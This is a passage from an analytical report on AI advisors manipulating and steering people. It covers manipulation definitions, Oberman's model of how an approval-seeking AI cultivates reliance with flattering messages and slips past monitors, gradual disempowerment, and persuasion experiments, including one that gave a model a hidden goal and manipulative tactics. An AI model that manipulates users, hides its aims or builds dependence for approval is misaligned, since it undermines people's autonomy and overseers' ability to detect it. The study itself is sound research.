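P(*A*, given that my later probability for *A* is *r*) = *r*.

If the teacher knew that she would be 80% sure of something tomorrow, she should be 80% sure of it now. This principle has exceptions, since people forget things and get drunk. Demski calls a change of opinion legitimate when it comes from a process that satisfies the principle. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in their desires as legitimate. Byrnes thought "legitimate" was a better word than "not manipulated" for a complicated set of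 human preferences, but still not a precise definition. The teacher can still sensibly ask beforehand whether she would trust the opinions she would hold after an hour with the advisor. Her answer would have to rest on the advisor's record of changing people's values well, which she can't easily check.

The third approach forbids the advisor from trying to influence what its listener ends up believing or wanting. It would supply relevant information and have no preference about the result. Byrnes thinks this fits ordinary intuitions fairly well. He rejects it because he wants future AIs to explain important and unwelcome truths, like a disagreeable nerd who notices that people are confused and keeps looking for a clearer explanation. An AI that does this is trying to change people's beliefs, which are closely connected to their desires.

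One commenter suggested that the AI should try hard to get people to understand the evidence and arguments it had found, but not try to influence their final conclusion. If they fully understood an argument and still dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI would let them. Another commenter would let the AI influence beliefs on the question it was asked, while ignoring what people might do as a result. If it had a wider concern, it would usually have to state it openly, in a note for instance, rather than slant the discussion to get a particular result.

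This looks like the best of the five for an advisor that is already honest. It could explain the pension rules until the teacher understood them, without caring whether she then stayed. If two explanations were equally clear, it could use the shorter one, or start with the facts that would surprise her most. It would still know which decision each explanation would lead her to, but it would no longer choose between them on that basis. The drawback is that a benevolent advisor would sometimes have to let her make a choice she would regret for ten years, because she had understood the evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion. Evidence also couldn't settle how much a craft ought to matter to her.

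Limiting the advisor's impact seems less promising. The idea is that changing people's goals has unusually large effects, so an AI that avoids large effects will tend to leave their goals alone. Byrnes objects that good advice also has large effects, and a single true fact can too. Telling the teacher about the evening course might change the next twenty years of her life, so an advisor limited in this way would tend not to mention it. Its designers would also have to decide what counts as a large effect. A change that most people would hardly notice might be a disaster for someone with unusual priorities, so any measure of impact includes a view about what matters.

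The last approach relies on human judgement instead of definitions. The AI would learn which kinds of influence people in general, and the person it is advising in particular, consider good or bad, and would use only the good ones. Byrnes expects people who work on language models to find this the obvious solution. He says people should ideally judge the influence before it happens, because someone who has been brainwashed is glad of it afterwards. His main worry is that human judgement can change. An AI with a strong goal of its own might gradually shift people's standards without violating the standards they hold at each step.

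Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher who had commented on a draft, agreed that there is no sharp line, because what people want in the long run isn't well defined. But he thought human judgement would be good enough that people could get a future they liked a great deal, even if it might not be the one they wanted most. In his version, a user tells the AI not to do anything the user would consider manipulation, and to report any doubtful cases. An AI with a slight fondness for pink ponies, the running example in that discussion, might say that it planned to keep presenting futures in ways that made ponies look wonderful, and the user could allow or forbid this.

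Herd's opponent replied that such an AI might arrange for the user never to ask the awkward question. Looking at the thought experiment from outside, he expected severe manipulation that the person inside it would not notice. Herd answered that an AI that really wanted to follow the instruction would use its full intelligence to obey it, not to get around it. That is a large assumption about real systems, but it is more or less built into the scenario. Herd's approach then protects the teacher well, as long as she has views about how she wants to be influenced that she held before the advisor started talking.

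Another commenter thought this kind of pessimism ignored the easy cases, since people consent to therapy and life coaching, and consent turns influence into guidance. The reply was that a fair number of those people later feel that their therapist or coach manipulated them. People who consent are predicting that their future selves will be glad of the change, and they can be wrong.

John Wentworth, in a reply, challenged Byrnes's suspicion that there is nothing precise to find. He argued that a general intelligence solves large problems by dividing them into smaller ones, and that the parts working on these must not hijack one another, or the whole would never finish anything. He concluded that any powerful mind must contain some workable form of non-manipulation, though he conceded that his argument doesn't show what that form is. Byrnes doubted that people work this way. Someone drying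 a wet sweater to look nice that evening doesn't shrink it in a hot dryer, because they keep the evening in mind throughout. Even if Wentworth is right, the parts of a mind serve a goal that the whole mind already has, whereas the teacher may be talking to the advisor because she doesn't yet have a goal.

### Asking the advisor what it is trying to do

People can judge better if they can find out what the AI is doing. In the 2018 comments on *The limits of corrigibility*, Paul Christiano suggested asking it. If it gave a misleading answer, he could ask related questions until he noticed an inconsistency, unless the AI maintained an elaborate web of lies. He hoped that repeated questioning would therefore not only catch individual cases but also clearly separate AIs that behaved as he wanted from those engaged in brazen deceit.

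This was also why he thought helpful behaviour could be stable. An AI that was roughly right about how to help would accept correction and get closer to right, like a ball rolling towards the bottom of a bowl. Mathematicians call the set of starting points that lead to the same place a basin of attraction.

The honest AI mentioned earlier, which gives too much weight to certain kinds of moral argument, falls between the two groups. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, described how it tries to make those arguments easy to understand and, as a side effect, makes them very convincing. Dai thought the same could happen with beliefs about facts and with choices of strategy. Christiano's test can reveal what an AI is trying to do, but not that it is sincerely mistaken about how to do it.

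Dai then asked whose correction the AI would accept. If it accepted correction only from the user as he was at the start, there would be no basin of attraction, because nothing would pull it back to his original view once it had talked him into a mistake. Christiano agreed that it had to be the current user. But then the point the AI is pulled toward moves whenever it changes the user's mind, and Dai feared that small errors could compound. If the teacher corrects the advisor on Monday and talks with it four more times that week, by Friday she will be correcting it by values that it helped to form.

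Christiano wanted people to be no worse off than if they had reflected in the normal way, and didn't claim to eliminate moral error. He also pointed out that new kinds of jobs, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and declining religion had changed people's values over the past few centuries without anyone's endorsement, perhaps by more than AI will. An aligned AI would at least be trying to keep such effects small. Dai expected superintelligent systems to have a much greater effect than other changes in communication, because most human interactions would pass through them. Christiano's comparison shows that outside influences shape everyone's values, but the teacher may still have a complaint if an advisor shapes hers, because the other influences don't excuse the advisor's.

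Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, said the difference lies in the AI's motive. He used the case of the billionaire choosing a charity. The AI has gone wrong if it steers him towards charities with low administrative costs because those are easier for it to evaluate, but it is behaving well if it does so because it has noticed that he is very frugal, even though it might use identical words in both cases.

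Motive explains why the same advice can seem manipulative from a salesman but not from a friend. But a good motive isn't enough to leave someone free, since many people with excellent motives run other people's lives. If it were enough, the advisor, which means well by assumption, would never manipulate anybody and the teacher would always be free. Shah's example of the frugal billionaire works better than his general principle. The case is acceptable because the AI was guided by something already true of the billionaire, whereas the teacher has no settled preference between security and a craft that could guide the advisor in the same way.

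### An advisor with nothing to hide

Anthropic's constitution includes a practical rule much like Christiano's question, but one that Claude applies to itself. The constitution calls it "a red flag for manipulation" if Claude is trying to influence someone "in ways that Claude wouldn't feel comfortable sharing", or in ways it expects would upset the person if they found out. Anthropic offers the rule as a heuristic, not a definition, and admits that the question of manipulation can get ethically complicated.

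The rule is easy to apply and identifies many kinds of manipulation. A salesman who invents a rival buyer would not want the customer to know, and a system that mentions a user's loneliness just as she is about to log off would have the same reason to hide what it was doing. The rule also allows tact. In one of the document's examples, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done anything differently. Claude shouldn't simply tell them that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight brings a clarity they didn't have at the time, and that their grief shows how much they cared. Claude would choose these words for their effect on a grieving person, but most people would not mind finding that out.

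Now suppose the advisor tells the schoolteacher everything. It says which way of opening the conversation would lead her to stay, which to leave and which to put off the decision, and adds that these forecasts take into account that she has heard them. It recommends starting with her Sunday evenings, which it predicts will lead her to leave, because it thinks she has always given too little weight to working with her hands. It asks whether she minds, and after thinking about it she says that this sounds fine. They talk for an hour, and everything the advisor says is true and relevant. In September she starts her training.

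The advisor was comfortable sharing its method, and she wasn't upset, so there is no red flag. The influence wasn't hidden or careless, and it didn't bypass her reason. If she had asked what the advisor was trying to achieve, it would have told her plainly. But she is leaving teaching largely because the advisor thought she should. Harms's comparison with silence would count against the advice, because the advice changed how much a craft matters to her. A ban on aiming at her conclusion would also count against it. The advice might also conflict with other parts of the constitution, because Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to encourage independent thinking.

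A defender can say that disclosure gave the decision back to her. She knew where each opening led, so in choosing an opening she knowingly chose a career. That would be convincing if she had a preference among the three results, but she asked for help because she had none, and people in that position often accept whatever a trusted advisor recommends. The advisor could also have worded the disclosure itself in several honest ways. Perhaps she would have chosen the pension if the advisor had listed the openings without recommending one. The advisor could disclose that too, but it would again have to decide how to word it.

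If she would pick the Sunday evenings however the advisor honestly described the choice, the advisor is no longer steering her, and the decision is hers in a fairly strong sense. If her answer changes with the wording, the advisor can tell her so, and she will at least know that she hasn't made up her mind.

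## Whether people can still refuse after long reliance

The schoolteacher could easily turn down the advisor's first suggestion, because she has run her own life for 45 years and knows whom else to ask. By the thousandth, she may be out of the habit of disagreeing. Oberman models how that could happen.

Oberman gives the everyday example of a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later, the driver follows the route turn by turn and couldn't work it out alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places but no longer overrules the assistant.

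### How reliance grows

The model divides a relationship into rounds. In each round the person either does what the latest message directs or does what they would have done anyway. Reliance, written ε, is the probability that they follow the message. What happens next is therefore a mixture:

x(t+1) ~ (1 − ε(t)) T₀(x(t)) + ε(t) D(x(t), m(t))

Here x is the person's situation and m is the message. T₀ gives the probabilities of what happens next if they act on their own, and D gives the probabilities if they comply. The advisor's words have no effect at ε = 0, and at ε = 1 the advisor is in effect acting directly.

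Reliance itself changes from round to round:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

The first term is the old reliance, which fades at the rate δ. The second is new reliance, where η is how strongly a message builds dependence. It applies only to the share of behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so early messages add the most. If η is 0.1 for every message and δ is 0.05, reliance climbs from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.185, and levels off at η/(η + δ), which is two thirds.

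A message can build reliance without changing what anyone does. Suppose the advisor tells the teacher to ring the college before she resigns, and she was already going to ring. The advice doesn't change what she does that day, but it may make her readier to follow the next suggestion. Someone monitoring the advisor for messages that change behaviour would find nothing wrong with this one.

For the same reason, a safety check at launch guarantees very little. A regulator could confirm that new users hardly ever follow the advisor, and could require that no message shift behaviour by more than the current level of reliance. But every message meets that requirement automatically, because it affects only the share of behaviour that follows the advice, so reliance can rise a long way without a violation. Oberman proves that no certificate based only on the starting level of reliance can put a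 useful limit on the eventual loss.

### What a person can still guarantee

Oberman defines power as what a person can still guarantee against the advisor's worst messages. In the paper's smallest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task they value, worth 1, and an easy alternative, worth 0. Without advice, they always choose the hard task. If the advisor always directs them to the easy one, they comply with probability ε, so they can guarantee only 1 − ε per round.

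More reliance can never raise this guarantee, provided the advisor can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. Suppose reliance rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The advisor could use the extra 0.3 to recommend whatever the person already had in mind, and the outcome would be the same as at 0.2. The worst the advisor can do at 0.5 is therefore at least as bad as the worst it could do at 0.2. This is true whatever the advisor's goals are.

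### When building dependence pays

An advisor's aims affect whether it tries to raise reliance. The advisor in the model seeks approval. Each round, the user rates its message at the message's quality plus αε, because people who already rely on a source question it less. The advisor can give a plain, maximally helpful answer, which builds no dependence, or it can "cultivate" with a message that is more flattering or engaging but slightly less useful. Cultivating lowers its approval by c now and adds to reliance later. Each round of delay multiplies the value of approval to the advisor by γ.

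Suppose it sends one cultivating message and gives plain answers from then on. In the next round reliance is higher by η(1 − ε) than it would have been, which brings in αη(1 − ε) of extra approval. That extra shrinks by a factor of 1 − δ every round after that. The total gain, in today's terms, is

γαη(1 − ε) × [1 + γ(1 − δ) + γ²(1 − δ)² + …] = γαη(1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

Cultivating pays if this is more than c. The gain is largest when ε is 0, so a message that doesn't pay then will never pay. Setting ε to 0 and rearranging gives the patience threshold:

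γ > c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

As reliance grows there is less left to gain, and at some point another cultivating message is no longer worth its cost. Setting the gain equal to c gives the level at which that happens:

stopping level = 1 − c(1 − γ(1 − δ)) / (αηγ)

If reliance doesn't fade, the advisor does best by cultivating reliance in every round until reliance reaches this level, and giving plain answers from then on. If reliance fades, the formula gives only an upper limit, and reliance settled below that limit in the cases Oberman computed.

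In the paper's main example α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0. The threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909, which roughly means looking 11 rounds ahead. An advisor with a discount factor of 0.95 looks about 20 rounds ahead, so it is patient enough. Its first cultivating message costs 0.1 and eventually returns 0.19. By the time reliance reaches about 0.47, after 64 such messages, the return has fallen to 0.1 and it stops. With the same numbers, more patient advisors go much further:

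| Discount factor | Rounds it looks ahead | Cultivating messages | Reliance when it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0 | no increase |
| 0.95 | 20 | 64 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 229 | 0.90 |

The result depends on the assumption that reliance never fades. If it faded by 5% a round, the threshold would rise to about 0.952, and the advisor with a discount factor of 0.95 would never cultivate reliance. If it faded by more than 10% a round, cultivating it would not be worthwhile for any advisor, however patient. People who consult an advisor occasionally may therefore be fairly safe from this incentive, but people who talk to it all day are less protected because their reliance has no time to fade.

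### What caps and resets secure

A cap is a limit on reliance that the conversation cannot change, such as a rule that the teacher may consult the advisor on only one decision in 20. It limits her future losses if the messages became harmful. In the example with the hard and easy tasks, a 5% cap guarantees her at least 0.95 per round.

The general guarantee is much weaker, because one bad decision can spoil many later rounds. With a cap of ε and a discount factor of γ, it allows a loss of up to ε/(1 − γ)² out of a possible 1/(1 − γ). If the cap is 5% and γ is 0.9, she could lose up to 5 out of 10. If γ is 0.95, the bound is 20 out of 20, so the guarantee gives no protection. Even with a cap, an advisor that wants approval still gains by building reliance up to the limit.

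A reset can remove the advisor's motive to build dependence. It ends the session after a fixed number of rounds and returns reliance to zero, which leaves the advisor less time to benefit. In the main example, a cultivating message at the start of a 15-round session raises approval in the remaining 14 rounds. These increases are worth 0.097 in total, slightly less than the 0.1 the advisor loses by sending the message. In a 16-round session they are worth 0.102, so the advisor gains more than it loses. With these numbers, an 11-round session would remove the motive however patient the advisor was.

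Resetting the advisor by deleting its records of the teacher would not remove her trust in it, and she might begin the next session almost as reliant as she ended the last one. Oberman allows for this by letting people start each session already somewhat reliant, in which case the reset does little to limit their reliance. The reset also does little if rapport builds quickly. If each message made a fifth of a person's remaining independent behaviour depend on the advisor, 14 messages would take a complete newcomer to a reliance of about 96%.

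Neither caps on reliance nor resets undo steering that has already happened. Oberman illustrates this with a good situation and a bad one that nobody can leave. Suppose a cap holds reliance at 5% and the advisor always recommends the step into the bad situation. Each person then has a 5% chance of taking that step in each round, so after 45 rounds about nine in ten have taken it. Resets only slow this down, because some influence returns within each session. If the teacher has resigned on the advisor's suggestion and the school has filled her post, no cap or reset will give her the job back. She can no longer refuse that advice, though she may be very glad she left.

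Both safeguards also have drawbacks, since a cap blocks good advice along with bad and a reset erases what the advisor has learned about her.

### How far this bears on a benevolent advisor

The threshold result doesn't apply directly to the advisor in the scenario, which wants people to do well and doesn't particularly want their approval. If α is zero, the threshold becomes 1 and the advisor never gains from cultivation.

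The same algebra works for other rewards, though. Suppose the advisor cares only about the teacher's welfare, and her life goes better in the rounds when she follows its advice. Then α is how much better her life goes in those rounds, and c is the small loss when the advisor uses a message to win her trust. With the same numbers, it would send the same 64 cultivating messages, for her own good. Its honesty would rule out false praise, but not warmth or a well-timed joke. It would send fewer only if it thought her independence was itself part of her good and gave it enough weight.

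Oberman's credit for help can cancel the overall loss without restoring the value a person can guarantee. Suppose an advisor always recommends the hard task the person values, and reliance has reached 0.47. The person gets the full value of 1 each round but can guarantee only 0.53. The credit for the advisor's help is the other 0.47, so the overall loss is zero. Oberman comments that the person "could not resist if it stopped".

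That is true in the model only because the model assumes it. To study the worst case, Oberman made reliance depend on how strongly messages cultivate it, and never on how good the advice is. In the model, a person with a reliance of 0.47 still follows nearly half of all messages after they become atrocious. But real drivers mostly stop when a navigation assistant directs them into a river. The shrinking guarantee is realistic for bad advice that people cannot recognise as bad, which could be most of the bad advice a superintelligence might give.

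The model also uses one number for two different conditions. The teacher might follow nearly half the advice because she looks at each suggestion and finds nothing wrong with it, or because she can no longer do without the advice. If people stay free because they can refuse, she is free only in the first case. For a benevolent advisor, this distinction probably matters more than the size of ε.

### What the model leaves out

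The model leaves out plans that people form from the content of the advice. Someone who makes such plans can guarantee themselves at least as much as the person in the model, so the model may overstate their loss. Any advantage disappears as reliance approaches 1, because at 1 their own plans never take effect.

The model also leaves out changes in what people want, so it measures every loss by what the person wanted at the start. If the teacher cares much less about her pupils after three years of conversations, leaving them may be a gain by her new standard, but the model still counts it as a loss.

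Oberman names a third omission, the loss of skill through disuse, which could leave a person who doesn't refuse the AI's advice unable to refuse it. Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model how this might happen in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. They track a person's skill at a repeated task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of the work the person delegates to an AI. In their model, skill grows with practice and decays with delegation. People delegate more when the AI does the task better than they do, and less when it does worse.

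If the delegated share stays fixed, a person's skill settles at a single level. If the share responds to results, there are two stable outcomes: the person is fully skilled and delegates nothing, or has no skill left and delegates everything. Small differences at the start can determine which outcome occurs. In the default example, where the AI's skill is 0.5, a person who starts with equal skill ends up fully skilled if they initially delegate slightly less than a third of the work, but loses all skill if they delegate slightly more.

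A more capable AI makes the second outcome more likely. As the AI's skill approaches 1, the safe amount of delegation falls towards zero. If the AI is never worse than the person, comparing results never gives the person a reason to take the work back. This happens even if the AI has no bad incentive, because people rely on it for its good performance. Lost skill is therefore a more direct worry about a benevolent superintelligence than approval-seeking is.

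The model assumes that somebody grades each piece of work, so it suits tax returns better than decisions about whether to leave a profession. People can also learn by studying what the AI produces. In a version of the model that includes this, a person who delegates everything keeps some skill, and if they learn as fast as they forget, their skill settles at half the AI's level. An advisor that explained its reasoning well could presumably help them keep more.

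Oberman expects neither caps nor resets to prevent the loss of skill. Huang and Vishnoi's results suggest that Oberman is too pessimistic about caps. With their default rate of decay, a person who always delegated a tenth of the work would settle at a skill of about 0.82. A reset is less useful, because forgetting the advisor doesn't bring back what the person used to know.

### When the people who set the limits rely on the advice

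A cap works only if the conversation can't change it, so someone outside the conversation has to set it. Oberman concedes that institutions consist of people who use the advice themselves, and that the results cover one relationship at a time. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take up the question of whether any cap could stay independent across a whole society.

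"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, the systems have less reason to look after people, and this could happen without any AI seeking power. Politicians might still officially make the decisions while asking AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

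Much of this doesn't apply to an advisor that can only talk, because farms, tax offices and armies would still need people, and soldiers could still refuse to fire on a crowd. The part about judgement does apply, since a soldier who wonders whether to refuse an order may well ask the advisor. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end point at which people keep their votes and formal authority but have lost the capacity to contest decisions.

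Suppose a legislature is debating a cap on how much people may use the advisor. Members ask it about the likely effects, their staff use it to draft the bill, and voters ask it whether the bill is a good idea. A benevolent advisor might recommend a strict cap, and the legislature might pass one as a result. People would then recover some independence by following advice. But how strict the cap was, and whether it survived the next election, could still depend on what the advisor told them.

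Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more people give up under a limit, the stronger their incentive to get around it, and a country that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't. That pressure would be severe with a good advisor. If a town limited how often its doctors could use a nearly infallible source of diagnoses, patients would die who would have lived in the next town, and their families would know. Asking the state to protect people's independence also makes them more dependent on the state, whose officials face the same temptation to rely on the advice.

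*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply, argues that truthful superintelligent assistants would warn leaders of a coming disaster early enough to prevent it, and that leaders would have every reason to do so. This is a strong point if the advisor is assumed to be honest. Such an advisor could also warn people that their skills were slipping and help them practise, and the skills they regained would be real even though the advisor had suggested the practice. The reply adds that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could turn out very well, since people are often selfish and incompetent. That may be right about the outcome, but good decisions do not obviously make people freer if they have handed those decisions over.

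In the comments on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one of the paper's co-authors replied that even fully aligned personal assistants might not solve problems that need everyone to act together. In an arms race where each side has its own superhuman diplomat, for example, the diplomats might negotiate a settlement, or they might get better at making threats that nobody can take back. The co-author was unsure, and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. A single advisor that everyone trusted would have the advantage of being able to tell all sides the same thing, but it would also leave them all relying on one source.

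The reply also suggests that people can deal with gradual problems as they appear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. A society that relied on the advisor for nearly everything could still recover if enough people remembered how to manage without it. Waiting for the problem to become obvious is risky because people may be losing that ability in the meantime, which is a good reason to set any cap early.

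In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as political conflict, organised opposition and people's tendency to resist when they feel pushed. History gives him some support, because societies have seldom adopted a powerful technology without a fight. The objection is weaker for advice that is kind and nearly always right, since most people wouldn't feel pushed. Some would probably still refuse on principle to consult the advisor. They would make worse decisions than their neighbours on many subjects, but they would keep the skills that others were losing, and a legislature that wanted a second opinion on its cap could ask them.

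## What experiments show about following and resisting AI advice

So far this report has assumed that the advisor influences people. Researchers have measured the influence of today's much weaker systems, mostly by having an AI argue for a position the researchers picked in advance. Fewer have studied what people do with AI advice about their own problems.

### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, giving the humans every chance to do well. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who argued for a set position, and rated the statement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human.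 A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Including a later experiment on donations, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations.

The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still beat them, along with every other group:

| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
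|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top finishers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved so little that it could have been chance. No individual human did as well as the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

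The AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much it can say. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The experiment doesn't show whether people weighed each claim or were just impressed by how many there were.

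Whether listeners felt that a persuader had made things up had almost nothing to do with how much of what the persuader said was inaccurate. One of the four senses of freedom was being able to judge advice and reject it, and people here mostly failed at the easiest part of that, spotting false statements. An honest advisor would not tell the schoolteacher anything false, but she would be no better at noticing if it left out something true.

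The effects had mostly worn off five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. This is somewhat reassuring about opinions, which people can revise at any time. It is less reassuring about the teacher's career, because the teacher could resign during a change of mind that lasts only two weeks.

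The AI could also change what people did. In the donation experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence. Professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered people another £1 several months later, they could not detect either effect.

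The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, with only £1 at stake. The teacher has friends and colleagues, who may well be more persuasive than strangers.

### What makes an AI persuasive

In earlier experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Giving it information about the listener added less than half a point. The researchers estimated that ten times as much training computation would add about 1.6 points.

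One of their methods was a crude version of steering. At each turn, the model drafted at least 12 replies. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted which reply would change the listener's mind the most, and the system sent that one. This added 2.3 points for two openly available models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

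The selection argument assumed an advisor that knows what every possible message would do. Choosing among a dozen drafts with a mediocre predictor gives only weak control. This is weak evidence about how much control a very good predictor would have when choosing among millions, but it suggests that current systems persuade mainly by supplying a lot of material and only slightly by tailoring the words to each person.

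Methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When told to use plenty of information, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of methods moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate. But when the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore looks more like a by-product of producing so many claims than a reason the claims persuaded people. An advisor with enough true and relevant facts would give up little influence by being honest.

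Volume may not be the whole explanation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. A conversation with an AI raised support by 20 percentage points for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. But the same instruction to use information gave no overall advantage in their first experiment, and it made GPT-4.1 noticeably less persuasive.

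Google DeepMind researchers studied manipulation, meaning roughly influence that bypasses reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, finance and health. In one condition, the researchers gave the Gemini 3 Pro model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the hidden goal but suggested no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided information cards. Afterwards, participants stated their views and could commit real money.

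The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, by amounts that differed between subjects and countries. How often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how much it changed people. This matters for the view that freedom depends on how advice persuades, because an inspector could not infer that an advisor had manipulated people from the number of minds it changed, or that it had little influence from finding no manipulative tactics in its conversations.

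### Taking advice on one's own problems

The teacher has a problem and wants help with it, unlike a stranger whom an AI has been asked to convert. The closest experiment to her situation is a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 people, representative of the UK population, talked to an AI for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and a control group discussed hobbies.

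Two to three weeks later, about 76% of people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with roughly 65% of those who had talked about careers. People were about as likely to follow advice with large or irreversible consequences as they were to follow minor suggestions, and 62% followed advice even on the problems they considered most serious. Giving the AI personal details about the user raised the overall rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

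Following the advice didn't obviously help. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed their problems felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, and by the follow-up there was no difference. A benevolent superintelligence would presumably give better advice than a 2024 chatbot, so these well-being results probably don't carry over to it, but people's readiness to act on advice about serious matters after a 20-minute conversation may well.

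That readiness is hard to measure, though. The figures are self-reported, and 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed the AI's advice, so the difference attributable to personal advice is about 16 percentage points. Some people will also have reported following advice to do what they already planned. The trial didn't compare the AI with a human adviser either, so it can't show whether people follow advice more readily from a machine than from a sensible person.

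Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Everyone chose a portfolio, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their choice. Half of them, selected at random, saw an aggressive recommendation, and the rest saw a conservative one. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of the advice from choices people would have made anyway.

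About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in people's final portfolios. For example, if one recommendation put 80% of the money into risky products and the other put in 20%, the two groups would end up about 22 percentage points apart. About 81% of people changed something, typically moving about halfway to the recommendation. They kept a good deal of their own first judgement, as defenders of weighing advice would hope.

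This quantity matters for the selection argument because it measures how much of a person's choice depends on which message they happened to get. It is well short of complete control, but it is large for a single table of numbers from a source that people knew only as "an AI". The advice changed how much risk people took but did not detectably improve their returns for the risk involved. How much risk to bear in old age depends partly on what a person values, as does the teacher's choice between security and a craft. In this experiment, a good part of people's answer depended on which model had written the recommendation.

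Half of the participants also saw a short explanation of the recommendation, which made no detectable difference. But an explanation does seem to matter if it is bad enough. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with a poor justification. Perhaps people mainly check an explanation for serious flaws and give it little more thought if they find none.

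People care about an advisor's reasons when they choose whom to ask for advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and then gave them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three AI advisors answered each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the person's values favoured and appealed to those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

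People wanted to ask the third advisor most often, 40% of the time. They apparently wanted a challenge that started from what they cared about, which gives some support to the idea that people use advice as material for their own decisions. This preference also suggests how an advisor could lower their guard, since it could present almost any recommendation in terms of the listener's values.

The participants were much warier of letting an AI act for them than of consulting one. When they considered using the same advisors for new tasks, they chose no advisor 12% of the time if it would only be consulted, and 38% of the time if it would act on their behalf. The choices were hypothetical, but the scenario's ban on the AI acting, which is meant to protect people, may also make them less wary of its advice.

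### Dependence outside the laboratory

Experiments rarely last long enough to show what happens after hundreds of conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Deferring to an AI doesn't count by itself. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see their situation clearly or act on their values. AI classifiers searched the conversations for signs of potential disempowerment.

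Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases were much more common where values matter most, making up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In some of these cases, people asked for word-for-word romantic messages over 50 or more exchanges and apparently sent them as written.

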